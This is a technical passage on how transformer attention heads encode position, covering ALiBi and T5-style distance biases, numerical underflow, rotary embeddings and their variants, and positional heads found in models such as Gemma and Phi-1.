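| Weight from the ALiBi bias alone | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| T5-style attention weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
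| Weight from the T5-style bias alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

ALiBi breaks the tie between the two articles, and the nearer "the" gets 60% of the attention because the head's content scores already favour "the". If all content scores were equal, "cat" would get 43% and the previous token 26%.

An ALiBi head can still approximate a previous-token head as some GPT-2 heads do, by giving a low content score to copies of the query's own token, but its attention won't be sharp. In a long text with otherwise equal content scores, the previous token gets a 1 − e^(−m) share of the attention, which is 39% for a slope of 1/2. The default slopes are below 1, so no head using them can exceed 63% this way. As in GPT-2, this method also fails when a word occurs twice in a row. Roughly a fifth of the BLOOM heads in O'Desky's survey lean negative, which such a content term would produce, although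 many other heads could have the same property.

The T5-style head needs a larger bias to keep its attention on the previous token in longer texts. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a bias of 6 at Δ = 1 gives the previous token 29% of the attention, because the softmax also includes 999 other tokens. A bias of 10 raises this to 96%. Tokens beyond the last range boundary all have the same bias, so their combined share grows as the text gets longer.

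In trained models, different heads do learn different distance biases. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) computed the positional kernels of a T5-style model, trained to translate artificial commands into sequences of actions, by applying a softmax to its learned bias curves. Several heads put most of their weight on one fixed offset, while others gave more weight to distant positions. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) also found that the curves varied across the heads of a T5 encoder.

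An induction head needs a distance bias that is nearly flat. If the earlier copy is 500 tokens back, an ALiBi slope of 1/256 subtracts 1.95 points from the attention score, which a good content match can easily make up, while a slope of 1/2 subtracts 250. From the architecture alone, we should therefore expect long-range induction heads in ALiBi models only among the heads with the flattest slopes.

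### Where the separation stops

A plain bias can't make the preferred offset depend on the query token. If two keys at offsets 1 and 4 have identical content, their scores differ by b(1) − b(4) for every query, because the content terms cancel. In the ALiBi example, the nearer "the" gets e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as much attention as the farther one, and this ratio would be the same if the last word were "mouse" or a full stop.

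*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how this restriction affects performance in small six-layer models. Each input was a random sequence containing two trigger words, and the model had to report the distance between them. Rotary embeddings did best, at about 93% accuracy, followed by position vectors added to the input. ALiBi did poorly, and a T5-style bias failed, as did a model without positional encoding, which scored 3.5%.

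The experiment shows that this task is hard for models with a bias to learn, not that they can't represent the answer. An ALiBi head that attends to a trigger word gives it a weight that falls with distance, so the head's output contains information about how far away the word is, and later layers could use it. Gu and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to training signals for ALiBi cancelling out across examples, though their proof relies on idealized assumptions about early training.

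On a second task, which was to count trigger words anywhere in the sequence, ALiBi did worst because its fixed penalty reduces attention to distant words. The learned bias, which could shrink towards zero, did well.

The separation also holds only within one head. As in the Shortformer variant, the content term in later layers can include information about order that earlier heads wrote into the residual stream. Raffel and colleagues note that later layers can become sensitive to offsets beyond 128 in this way, by combining local information. So a flat bias curve for a head in layer 10 doesn't prove that the head ignores position.

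T5 and ALiBi at least add no position to the values directly. Shaw's scheme also has a version that does, adding a second learned vector for each offset to the value:

vᵢⱼ = W_V xⱼ + a′_Δ

When a model adds distance vectors to the values, the head writes information about the distance to a token along with information about the token itself, so the OV circuit no longer describes the head's whole output. Shaw and colleagues tested an English-to-German translation model with distance vectors on the keys, the values, both or neither, and measured quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The model scored 25.8 with both, 25.8 with only the key vectors, 25.3 with only the value vectors and 12.5 with neither. The value vectors didn't improve the score when the key vectors were present, but on their own they supplied nearly all the positional information the model needed. An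 analyst who looked only at the attention scores of the value-only version would find no position term and might wrongly conclude that the model ignored word order.

### Numerical failure in ALiBi

An ALiBi weight is never zero in theory, but on a computer it becomes zero once the exponential is too small for the number format to represent. Schröder and colleagues call a head "blind" beyond the distance at which this happens. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the exponential becomes zero when its input reaches about −92.2. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is about −103.3.

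For the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, the study lists blindness distances from 124 tokens in the steepest head to 22,358 in the flattest. These figures correspond to a threshold of −87.3, at which numbers start to lose precision. The stated zero point of −92.2 would give 131 and 23,601. For Falcon-RW's 7-billion-parameter model, the distances range from 95 to 22,358. MPT's code clips the bias, and the study lists distances of 10 to 2,000 for its 7-billion-parameter model. All these distances assume a content score of zero, so a strong match can push the limit further out.

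In tests of all three models on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the number of zeroed weights closely followed the curve calculated from the slopes. In a 16-head layer with default slopes, about 37% of attention weights underflow to zero at a length of 2,048 tokens. The models' predictions became much worse at around 1.5 times the training length, but the decline didn't track the fraction of zeros.

To separate the causes, Schröder and colleagues trained models of 148 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, with three random seeds per design, and tested whether each model could retrieve a password. In the passkey test, the prompt gives the password twice, followed by filler sentences. In the needle test, the password appears once inside a real document. Scores are areas under the accuracy curve, with a maximum of 1.

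| Version of the bias | Passkey, within training length | Passkey, beyond it | Needle, within training length | Needle, beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ALiBi | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Bias never below −87 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| No head blind before 2,048 tokens | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on log(Δ + 1) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The second row comes closest to a clean test, since it prevents the underflow and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. It made almost no difference (the drop on the passkey test is well within the variation between seeds). This isn't surprising, because a weight of e^(−87) contributes nothing useful either. A head with slope 1/2 already reduces the weight of a key 30 tokens back by a factor of three million, so more distant keys would have little effect even if their weights didn't underflow to zero.

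The large improvement on the passkey test came from the logarithm, which replaces exponential decay with the much slower factor (Δ + 1)^(−m). This is more a different positional scheme than a numerical fix, and it did worse on the needle test. Schröder and colleagues suggest that weights of exactly zero may still matter during training because they pass no gradient back to distant tokens, but they did not test this.

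These biases complicate circuit analysis mainly because the QK table can overstate how strongly a head with a steep slope attends to distant tokens. A pair of tokens with a content score of 20 may look like the head's strongest match, but at a slope of 0.71 and a distance of 200 the bias is −141, so the match has no effect. The bias also keeps such a head from attending to the first token from late in a long text, although heads in many other models attend to that token heavily. It's better to record scores before the softmax, because a score can't be recovered from the logarithm of a weight that has become zero.

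### Why rotary embeddings replaced them

T5's bias slowed training considerably in some early implementations. Press and colleagues found that it at least halved training speed in their setup, although they also cite a benchmark on different hardware and software in which the slowdown was only 8.7%. ALiBi added almost no overhead, so overhead doesn't explain its decline as easily.

Software support seems to have contributed to the choice of rotary embeddings over ALiBi. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a report on a family of Chinese and English language models, says that most open models already used rotary embeddings. It adds that these worked better with Flash Attention, a fast implementation of attention, because ALiBi required passing an extra matrix of biases to the attention code. The developers found no significant difference in performance between the two methods in preliminary tests, and used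 rotary embeddings in their 7-billion-parameter model and ALiBi in the 13-billion one. Flash Attention added native support for ALiBi in December 2023, according to *HyPE* (2023), but by then several major model families used rotary embeddings.

Schröder and colleagues also point to later comparisons in which rotary embeddings outperformed ALiBi, though in their own small models the two reached almost the same validation loss (2.842 for rotary, 2.846 for ALiBi). *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, attributes the dominance of rotary embeddings partly to scores that depend on relative offset, but ALiBi's scores do too. Unlike a distance bias, rotary embeddings can also make the effect of distance depend on both tokens. This plausibly helps in large models, but none of these comparisons isolates it as the reason for their advantage.

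Researchers still use distance biases when they want to keep position separate from content. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) uses T5's learned bias table in the positional part of a text encoder. *What DINO saw* (2026) applies ALiBi to image models to reduce unwanted effects of position on their features.

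## Rotary embeddings and a query-key match that changes with distance

Rotary embeddings (RoPE) rotate the queries and keys, so the distance between two tokens changes how well they match. They add nothing to the residual stream or to the attention score. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the scheme in *RoFormer*, and EleutherAI's blog post *Rotary Embeddings* brought it to a wider audience the same year. In EleutherAI's tests on models with about 1.4 billion parameters, the rotary version reached a validation loss of 2.173, compared with 2.223 for T5's bias and 2.240 for learned position vectors.

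### One matrix for each offset

For a query at position i and a key at position j, a rotary head does the following:

1. It computes qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and kⱼ = W_K xⱼ as usual, then groups the numbers in each vector into pairs. Each pair is a rotation plane with its own frequency. In the original scheme, plane m of a head with d_h dimensions turns by ω_m = 10000^(−2m/d_h) radians per token, counting planes from 0.
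2. It turns each pair of the query counterclockwise by ω_m i. The matrix R(i), which has a 2×2 rotation block for each plane and zeros elsewhere, does this for all the pairs at once. The key becomes R(j) kⱼ in the same way.
3. It takes the dot product of the two rotated vectors, qᵢᵀ R(i)ᵀ R(j) kⱼ.

The transpose of a rotation turns a vector back by the same angle. Turning back by m steps and forward by n steps is the same as turning by n − m, so R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n − m). With Δ = i − j, the absolute positions disappear from the score:

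score(i, j) = qᵢᵀ R(−Δ) kⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK(Δ) xⱼ, where W_QK(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(−Δ) W_K

EleutherAI's post also derives the rotation in reverse, starting from the requirement that the score depend only on the two vectors and the distance between them. It treats each pair as a complex number, and the solution keeps each number's length and adds an angle that grows by the same amount at every position. O'Desky proves more generally that if the changes for d tokens and for e tokens always combine into the change for d + e tokens, then every offset's matrix comes from repeating a single one-token step. That step could be a rotation, or a rotation that also shrinks the vectors.

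Rotary embeddings replace the single matrix W_QK with a family of matrices, one for each offset between query and key. Outside interpretability, *BELT* (2026), a method for compressing the keys that a model stores while generating text, also accounts for the offset when it estimates how an error in a stored key would change the attention scores. We can still use a fixed matrix if we move the rotations onto the residual-stream vectors, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does for Gemma 2, but the matrix's inputs then depend on absolute position.

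Papers use different sign conventions. *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) measures the offset as j − i, which removes the minus sign inside R. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) uses i − j but writes R(Δ), which corresponds to planes that turn clockwise. Mixing up the two conventions turns "one token back" into "one token ahead", so a previous-token head would seem to prefer a token that the causal mask hides. Comparing a few hand-computed scores with the model's can catch this mistake.

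Implementations also differ in how they pair dimensions. EleutherAI's post includes two implementations. One pairs neighbouring dimensions, and the other pairs each dimension in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. In a 64-dimensional head, the first implementation pairs dimension 1 with dimension 2, and the second pairs it with dimension 33.

### Cosine and sine parts

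In a single plane, let the query be (q₁, q₂) and the key (k₁, k₂) before rotation. Multiplying out the 2×2 rotation gives that plane's contribution to the score:

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(ωΔ) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin(ωΔ)

The first bracket is the ordinary dot product. The second is largest when the key is a quarter turn counterclockwise from the query. *Momentum Attention* (2026) gives the same formula but with the offset as j − i, which is correct only if the planes rotate clockwise.

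The same split works for the matrices. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two rows of W_Q that produce the query's pair in plane m, and let b₁ and b₂ be the matching rows of W_K. Then

A_m = a₁ᵀb₁ + a₂ᵀb₂, B_m = a₁ᵀb₂ − a₂ᵀb₁

W_QK(Δ) = Σ_m [cos(ω_m Δ) A_m + sin(ω_m Δ) B_m]

A head with 128-dimensional queries has 64 planes, so it has 64 A matrices and 64 B matrices, each of rank 2 at most. A text of 4,096 tokens has 4,096 different offsets, but the matrix for each offset is a weighted sum of the same 128 matrices. The weights are known before the model is examined. In a plane with ω = 0.1, for example, only A contributes at Δ = 0, and B has nearly all the weight at Δ = 16.

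At Δ = 0 the sines vanish and the family reduces to the sum of the A matrices, which is the usual W_QK. Bento calls this the static term and treats the difference between W_QK(Δ) and W_QK(0) as a positional perturbation. The split is exact, but the static term describes only how a token matches itself, or would match another token at the same position. It does not describe what the head looks for regardless of position.

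### One plane with ω = 1

Suppose the query in this plane is (1, 0) and the key is (0.54, 0.84), which has length 1 and points one radian counterclockwise from the query. The first bracket is 0.54 and the second is 0.84, so the score is 0.54 cos Δ + 0.84 sin Δ, which equals cos(Δ − 1). At Δ = 0, 1 and 2, the scores are 0.54, 1 and 0.54. The score is 1 at Δ = 1 because a query one token after the key is rotated one radian further in this plane, which lines it up with the key.

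This is the rotary version of a previous-token head, and trained models contain something like it. In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) measured the angle between the average query and the average key for each plane and head of Phi-1, a small Microsoft coding model. Among heads with large vectors in the ω = 1 plane, the angle is close to one radian, so the match peaks at a distance of one token.

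If the head in our example looked two tokens back, the key would sit two radians from the query and the score would be cos(Δ − 2). The score at Δ = 0 would be −0.42, so an analyst who checked only the static matrix would see a negative match, even though the head strongly matches the same tokens at Δ = 2.

A sinusoidal pair also contributed the curve cos(Δ − 1) to the previous-token head built from position vectors. There the curve was a separate term, added to the head's preference for particular words. In a rotary head, the curve is multiplied by the lengths of the query and the key, which depend on the tokens. The two cases below use "the dog chased the cat" again, with the query at "cat" and only this plane. In the first, the lengths of query and key multiply to 3 for every word. In the second, the key for "the" is twice as long.

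| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
| Offset Δ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score, equal keys | −2.97 | −1.25 | 1.62 | 3.00 | 1.62 |
| Attention weight, equal keys | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Score, longer key for "the" | −5.94 | −1.25 | 1.62 | 6.00 | 1.62 |
| Attention weight, longer key for "the" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

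Doubling the key raises the score of the nearer "the" by 3 and lowers the score of the farther one by about 3. With added position vectors or a distance bias, a first-layer head's content preference for "the" would raise both scores by the same amount. The rotary score has no single number for that preference, because the word's contribution changes sign with distance.

### Content and position in the same weights

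Tokens can also change the angle, and then they change which offset the head prefers. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, make this explicit by writing each pair as a length and an angle. In the sign convention used so far, the contribution of one plane is

|q| |k| cos(ωΔ − (φ_k − φ_q))

where φ_q and φ_k are the angles of the unrotated query and key. Both angles come from the tokens' residual-stream vectors, through the same rows of W_Q and W_K that set the lengths.

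A head can use this to score different kinds of word highest at different distances. Suppose the query comes from a noun, adjective keys are one radian ahead of the query, and article keys are two radians ahead. In the ω = 1 plane, an adjective scores 1 directly before the noun and 0.54 two tokens before it, while an article scores 0.54 and 1 in the same positions. In "the big dog", both "the" and "big" would therefore score 1. A T5 or ALiBi head can't do this, because its position bias doesn't depend on the tokens. In the four-way split of the score that O'Desky uses, all of a rotary head's position dependence is in the part that involves both tokens.

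For a previous-token head to treat all words alike, the queries of different tokens must share a direction in the plane, and so must the keys. We can write each query and key as its average over tokens, q̄ or k̄, plus a remainder, and expand the score into four terms, much as we did for GPT-2. One term, q̄ᵀ R(−Δ) k̄, depends only on the offset and works as a distance bias. The other three also change with the offset, including the one that compares the two remainders. In GPT-2's first layer, that token-to-token comparison was the only part that did not depend on position.

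Some models store part of these averages in their weights. Phi-1 adds one constant vector to every query and another to every key, and an analyst can rotate the two against each other to get a position-only curve without any data. According to Jonasson's comparison of the three models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have no such constants. In those two models, the shared direction has to come from something common to all the residual-stream vectors.

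An induction head's match, by contrast, should survive at any distance. In the ω = 1 plane, a match at Δ = 0 would be multiplied by −0.88 at Δ = 500, making it a mismatch. In the slowest plane of a 128-dimensional head, which needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn, the factor would still be 0.998. So we expect induction heads to match in slow planes.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that mixing "what" with "where" makes some tasks hard to learn. In their Indirect Indexing test, the model sees a string of letters, one letter from it, and a shift such as −3, and must name the letter three places to the left of the given one. Small rotary models averaged 11% accuracy over three seeds, compared with 95% for the group's alternative, PoPE. PoPE makes every length positive and takes the angles from position alone, apart from one learned constant per plane, so the tokens can no longer shift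 a plane's preferred offset.

PoPE also rotates every query dimension separately, which doubles the number of frequencies, so comparing it with rotary embeddings changes two things at once. The ablations suggest that the extra frequencies aren't the reason for the improvement. On ordinary web text, a 124-million-parameter model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 21.33 with PoPE, 21.55 with rotary embeddings, and 21.57 with PoPE minus the step that makes lengths positive. The gap between PoPE and rotary embeddings is far smaller on web text than on the letter puzzle, which may mean that ordinary language rarely needs the two kinds of match to be independent.

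This result fits reasonably well with the experiments of Gu and colleagues, where rotary models were best at reporting the distance between two trigger words. That task requires a response to a particular token at a particular distance, and a rotary head can represent this combination directly. Indirect Indexing instead requires the content match and the shift to vary independently. Even PoPE separates them only within a plane. If two planes have different learned constants, a token with a large key in one plane will score highest at a different offset than a token with a large key in the other.

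### Rotation planes as a preferred basis

Without rotation, the individual coordinates of a query have no fixed meaning. We can multiply W_K by any invertible matrix M and W_Q by the inverse transpose of M. This changes the queries and keys but not the attention weights, because the score then contains W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ M W_K, where M cancels. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that sinusoidal position vectors leave this freedom intact, since they only shift the inputs. A plain distance bias doesn't affect it either.

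Rotation puts a matrix in the middle:

W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ R(−Δ) M W_K

With rotary embeddings, M cancels at every offset Δ only if it commutes with R(−Δ). When all the planes have different frequencies, such matrices rotate and rescale each plane separately. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, this is the only freedom left between queries and keys. For a 64-dimensional head, the number of free parameters falls from 4,096 to 64, an angle and a scale for each of 32 planes.

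The planes are therefore a preferred basis, so what a head does in its fastest plane depends on the model's behaviour and not on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Within a plane, rotating the query and key together changes nothing, so their directions matter only through the angle between them. This is why Jonasson could compare that angle across heads. Likewise, their lengths matter only through their product, because doubling the keys in a plane and halving the queries leaves the match unchanged.

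Comparisons between whole query vectors are still unreliable. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that, even with rotary embeddings, the angles and lengths of queries or keys can change without any change in what the model computes. For example, the queries (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), which have two planes each, have a cosine similarity of 0. If we divide the queries' second-plane components by ten and multiply the keys' by ten, all the scores stay the same, but the similarity of the queries rises to 0.98. Yao and colleagues note that residual-stream vectors don't have this problem, because changing the head's internal basis doesn't change them.

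*GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for a basis in which a model's numbers are easier to store at low precision. It can use any rotation between values and outputs, but it doesn't try to rotate queries and keys, because rotary embeddings leave only one free angle per plane, which is too few parameters to remove outliers.

Tran and colleagues also conclude that rotary attention represents a strictly larger class of functions, because fewer settings of its weights are redundant, and they offer this as a reason for its popularity. The difference is small, though. With a 768-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional heads, W_Q and W_K contain 98,304 numbers, of which about 4,000 are redundant in ordinary attention but not in rotary attention. A rotary head also can't do everything an ordinary head can. If every plane rotates, no choice of weights gives a content match that ignores distance exactly.

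### Models that rotate only some dimensions

Partial rotary models get around that last limit by leaving some dimensions of each query and key alone. Jonasson writes their score as a sum over the rotated planes plus an ordinary dot product over the remaining dimensions. In matrix form,

W_QK(Δ) = C + Σ_m [cos(ω_m Δ) A_m + sin(ω_m Δ) B_m]

where C comes from the unrotated rows of W_Q and W_K and is the same at every offset. Phi-1 rotates 32 of its 64 dimensions, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite rotates 64 of 192. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model rotates all 128.

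C is a true content term, like the single matrix in an ALiBi model, and an induction head could do all its matching there. But the rotated planes still compare tokens, so they mix content and position, and a head could also use them for content matches that change slowly with distance. Jonasson hoped that partial rotation would make it easier to tell semantic features from positional ones, but studied only the rotated planes. This leaves open how cleanly trained models separate content from position.

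The preferred basis also covers only part of the head. Unrotated dimensions in effect all have frequency zero, and dimensions that share a frequency can mix freely. In Phi-1, each head has 32 unrotated dimensions, which allow any invertible 32×32 change of basis. A single coordinate among them therefore has no meaning of its own, but each of the 16 rotated planes does.

### The OV circuit and RoVE

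Rotary embeddings don't change the values. A head still writes W_O W_V xⱼ, multiplied by the attention weight, however far back token j is. So the OV circuit is a single matrix, and Elhage and colleagues' separation of "where the head attends" from "what it copies" still holds.

García-Castellanos and colleagues change this with RoVE, which rotates the values as well. Each value turns by the angle for its own position, the head takes the weighted average, and then it turns the result back by the angle for the query's position. The OV circuit becomes a family just like the QK circuit:

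W_OV(Δ) = W_O R(−Δ) W_V

The method adds no parameters and doesn't change the formula for the attention scores. The team trained GPT-2-style models with 124 and 354 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, with texts of 1,024 tokens. For the larger model:

| Test | Rotary | RoVE |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot task score (higher is better) | 0.166 | 0.186 |
| Perplexity at 1,024 tokens | 15.64 | 15.52 |
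| Perplexity at 4,096 tokens | 840 | 311 |
| Perplexity at 4,096 tokens, with YaRN | 48.6 | 18.4 |

YaRN slows the rotation in some of the planes so that a model copes better with texts longer than its training length. The improvement in perplexity is slight within the training length and large beyond it, but without YaRN both models are nearly useless at those longer lengths, so the last row is the more relevant comparison. The error bars on the retrieval tests show variation between test samples, not between training runs. García-Castellanos and colleagues suspect that it helps when the scores and the values drift together at unfamiliar distances, but they haven't tested this.

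Their paper also finds the same operation in several earlier systems, including DeepSeek-V4 and models that combine camera views. DeepSeek-V4 shares stored vectors between keys and values, so rotating the keys also rotates the values, and the model rotates the output back to correct for this. At least one major language model therefore already has an OV circuit that depends on distance.

Ordinary rotary embeddings let an analyst use one OV matrix for every offset. When values are rotated too, each offset needs its own OV matrix, although the head's output is still a linear function of its inputs once the attention pattern is frozen. In the ω = 1 plane, a value copied from three tokens back is turned by three radians, which almost reverses it. An induction head is supposed to promote the token it attends to at any distance, so in such a model it could not use fast planes for copying, just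 as it cannot use them for matching.

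## What the fast and slow rotations are used for

In the formula for a rotary plane's speed, ω_m = 10000^(−2m/d_h), the number 10,000 is the base, which developers choose before training. Plane m completes a full turn every

λ_m = 2π / ω_m = 2π · base^(2m/d_h) tokens

This number is the plane's wavelength. With the original base and 128 dimensions, the wavelengths run from about 6 to about 54,000 tokens, and each is about 15% longer than the one before.

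A larger base lengthens every wavelength except the first, which is always 2π tokens. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) lists the bases of four open models with 128-dimensional heads. The other columns below are calculated from the formula, without the extra slowing that some models apply for long texts.

| Base | Models | Wavelength of plane 32 | Wavelength of the slowest plane | Planes (of 64) that turn less than once in 4,096 tokens |
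|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Llama 2 7B | 628 | 54,000 | 18 |
| 500,000 | Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B | 4,400 | 2.6 million | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | Qwen2.5 7B | 6,300 | 5.1 million | 33 |

The slowest planes barely turn within a text, so a head can use them to match content at almost any distance. Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest plane of OLMo-2 turns by about half a degree. The slowest plane of Llama 2 turns by 27 degrees, which reduces a perfect match to 0.89 of its value.

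Fast planes are better at telling neighbouring tokens apart. If a plane's match peaks at the right offset, the score one token away is lower by 1 − cos ω times the lengths of the query and key in that plane. The factor 1 − cos ω is 0.46 for ω = 1 but only 0.005 for ω = 0.1. To score the previous token 3 points above its neighbours, a head needs the product of these lengths to be about 6.5 when ω = 1 and about 600 when ω = 0.1.

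### Why a head needs several frequencies

The rotary previous-token head with one plane at ω = 1 has the same weakness as the sinusoidal version, since its score at Δ = 7 is 0.96, almost as high as at Δ = 1. A second plane with ω = 0.5, also set to peak at Δ = 1, removes this false match but leaves others.

| Offset Δ | ω = 1 | ω = 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
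| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.03 |
| 13 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.80 |
| 26 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

If the lengths multiply to 3 in both planes, the token at Δ = 13 gets 56% as much attention as the previous token, and the one at Δ = 26 gets 97%. A third plane with ω = 0.1 lowers both totals, but the total at Δ = 64 is then 2.98 out of 3. The planes keep returning to their peaks together because these frequencies are simple fractions of each other. Real heads have frequencies such as 1, 0.87 and 0.75, so their peaks coincide less often.

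*WavePrune* (2026) addresses the repetition by limiting each plane to a local range of offsets suited to its frequency, and it works on pretrained models without further training. According to its subtitle, one period is "often enough", which would mean that a plane's later peaks contribute little that a model needs.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

In *Round and Round We Go!* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues gave an influential account of how trained models use the different rotation planes. They studied Google's Gemma 7B, which has 128 planes per head and a base of 10,000.

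Barbero and colleagues first disputed a common explanation, originally offered by Su and colleagues, that rotary embeddings work because rotation weakens attention to distant tokens. Rotation does have this effect when the query and key point the same way before rotation, as in the usual demonstration with vectors of all ones. But for any nonzero query and any offset, they constructed a key whose score is highest at that offset. For random query and key vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance.

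Barbero and colleagues then prove that a single head without positional encoding cannot be a reliable previous-token head. Their counterexample is the sequence "BOS x x", where BOS is the special token that opens the text. The two copies of x receive equal attention, like the two copies of "the" in the earlier example, so neither can receive more than half. A previous-token head must be able to put arbitrarily close to 100% of its attention on the previous token. The proof covers only a single head, not several layers together, but Gemma has a previous-token head in its first layer, where it cannot use the output of earlier heads.

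A rotary head can attend to the previous token by using the arrangement from the one-plane example in every plane, with each key one step ahead of the query. The share of attention on the previous token then approaches 100% as the vectors get longer. The proof requires that no other offset returns the plane to exactly the same angle. With only one plane, this guarantee is very weak because other offsets can come close to that angle. For ω = 1, 710 radians is within 0.0001 radians of 113 full turns, so the score at Δ = 711 is only about two billionths below the maximum at Δ = 1. In practice, a head therefore needs several planes.

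To see which planes Gemma uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the queries and keys in each plane over ten Shakespeare quotations. The product of the two lengths is the most that a plane can add to the score. In every layer, the slow planes had by far the longest vectors, though the first and last layers also used fast planes to some extent. The pattern was nearly the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic, and it was absent from the values, which Gemma doesn't rotate. Llama 3.1 8B also favoured slow planes. Its bands of long vectors start at about 0.0003 radians per token, compared with 0.0006 in Gemma, although Llama's base is 50 times larger.

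The heads that stood out for using fast planes were positional. In the first layer, head 5 attends from each token to itself and head 8 attends to the previous token. A head in the last layer also attends from each token to itself and relies mainly on the fastest planes. Barbero and colleagues don't know why Gemma learned heads that attend from a token to itself, and suggest that it may be a flaw in training.

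They also compared the actual scores with the largest scores that the vectors' lengths allow. In the two self-attending heads, the scores reached about 70% to 90% of this maximum, so the queries and keys nearly coincide, as in the construction. The previous-token head reached only 18% to 45%. This is weaker evidence that Gemma learned almost the same construction, but the head is still extremely sharp. On a sample of seven tokens, the previous token scored at least 10 points higher than the current one, so it gets tens of thousands of times as much attention.

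One head combines both kinds of plane. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. Barbero and colleagues think the fast planes detect an apostrophe one token back. A slow plane with ω ≈ 0.0002 separates BOS from everything else:

| Vector in the slow plane | Components | Dot product with the usual query |
|---|---|---|
| Query of any token except BOS | (−4.1, 11.3) | |
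| Key of any token except BOS | (11.2, −3.5) | −85.5 |
| Key of BOS | (−2.5, 1.3) | 24.9 |

After division by 16, the square root of the head's 256 dimensions, this plane adds about 7 more to the attention score for BOS than to the scores for other tokens. The plane turns by only about 1.6 radians over 8,000 tokens, so BOS keeps its advantage throughout Gemma's context.

Barbero and colleagues conclude that attention heads use fast planes for position and probably use slow planes for "semantics", meaning what the tokens are. The heads they examined support the first claim well. The apostrophe head is weaker evidence for the second, because its slow plane only distinguishes the first token from all the others.

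### Leaving the slowest planes unrotated

Even a slow plane eventually turns far enough to disrupt a match. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating plane can't keep attending to a chosen token in all sufficiently long texts. For example, a plane turning at 1/10,000 of a radian per token completes about two turns over 128,000 tokens. They think this is why Llama 3's developers raised the base to 500,000.

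Their own remedy, p-RoPE, stops rotating the slowest planes and leaves the rest unchanged. The number p is the fraction of planes that still rotate. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch for 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens, with separate runs on English Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text.

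| Scheme | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Rotary, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Rotary, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Slowest quarter unrotated (p = 0.75) | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters unrotated (p = 0.25) | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Ordinary partial rotation | 4.454 | 6.456 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated gave the best result on both datasets, but it improved on standard rotary embeddings by only about 0.5% on Wikipedia and 0.01% on FlanV2, and the table has no error bars. It is safer to conclude that rotating the slowest planes contributes almost nothing at this length. Karypis and colleagues cite later work in which removing the rotation from the slowest planes of trained models also did little harm.

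The reversed experiment, which left the fastest quarter of the planes unrotated, is harder to explain. If the other planes kept their speeds, the fastest of them turned at about 0.1 radians per token. Yet the model did slightly better than the standard one on Wikipedia and only slightly worse on FlanV2. We would expect a larger drop in performance if fast planes were the only practical way to attend to the previous token. Presumably the model can make up for the missing planes with longer vectors or by combining heads across layers, as GPT-2 does, but Barbero and colleagues did not look for previous-token heads in this model.

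### Slow planes that lower every score

Jonasson found that many slow planes with long vectors do a positional job. He worked with the position-only part of the score, the match between a head's average query and average key. In one plane it is

d(Δ) = |q̄| |k̄| cos(φ − ωΔ)

where φ is the counterclockwise angle from the average query to the average key. (The paper prints a plus sign, but its results follow only with a minus.) A plane is a **rotary offset feature** if d(Δ) stays below its starting value d(0) at every distance up to the context length L. This requires two things:

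1. **The frequency must be below 2π/L.** Otherwise the plane completes a full turn within the context and returns to its starting value.
2. **The angle φ must be above π + Lω/2.** The match falls at first only if φ is more than half a turn. It reaches its lowest point after the query has turned by φ − π, and it is back at its starting value after twice that, 2(φ − π). This has to be more than the total rotation Lω.

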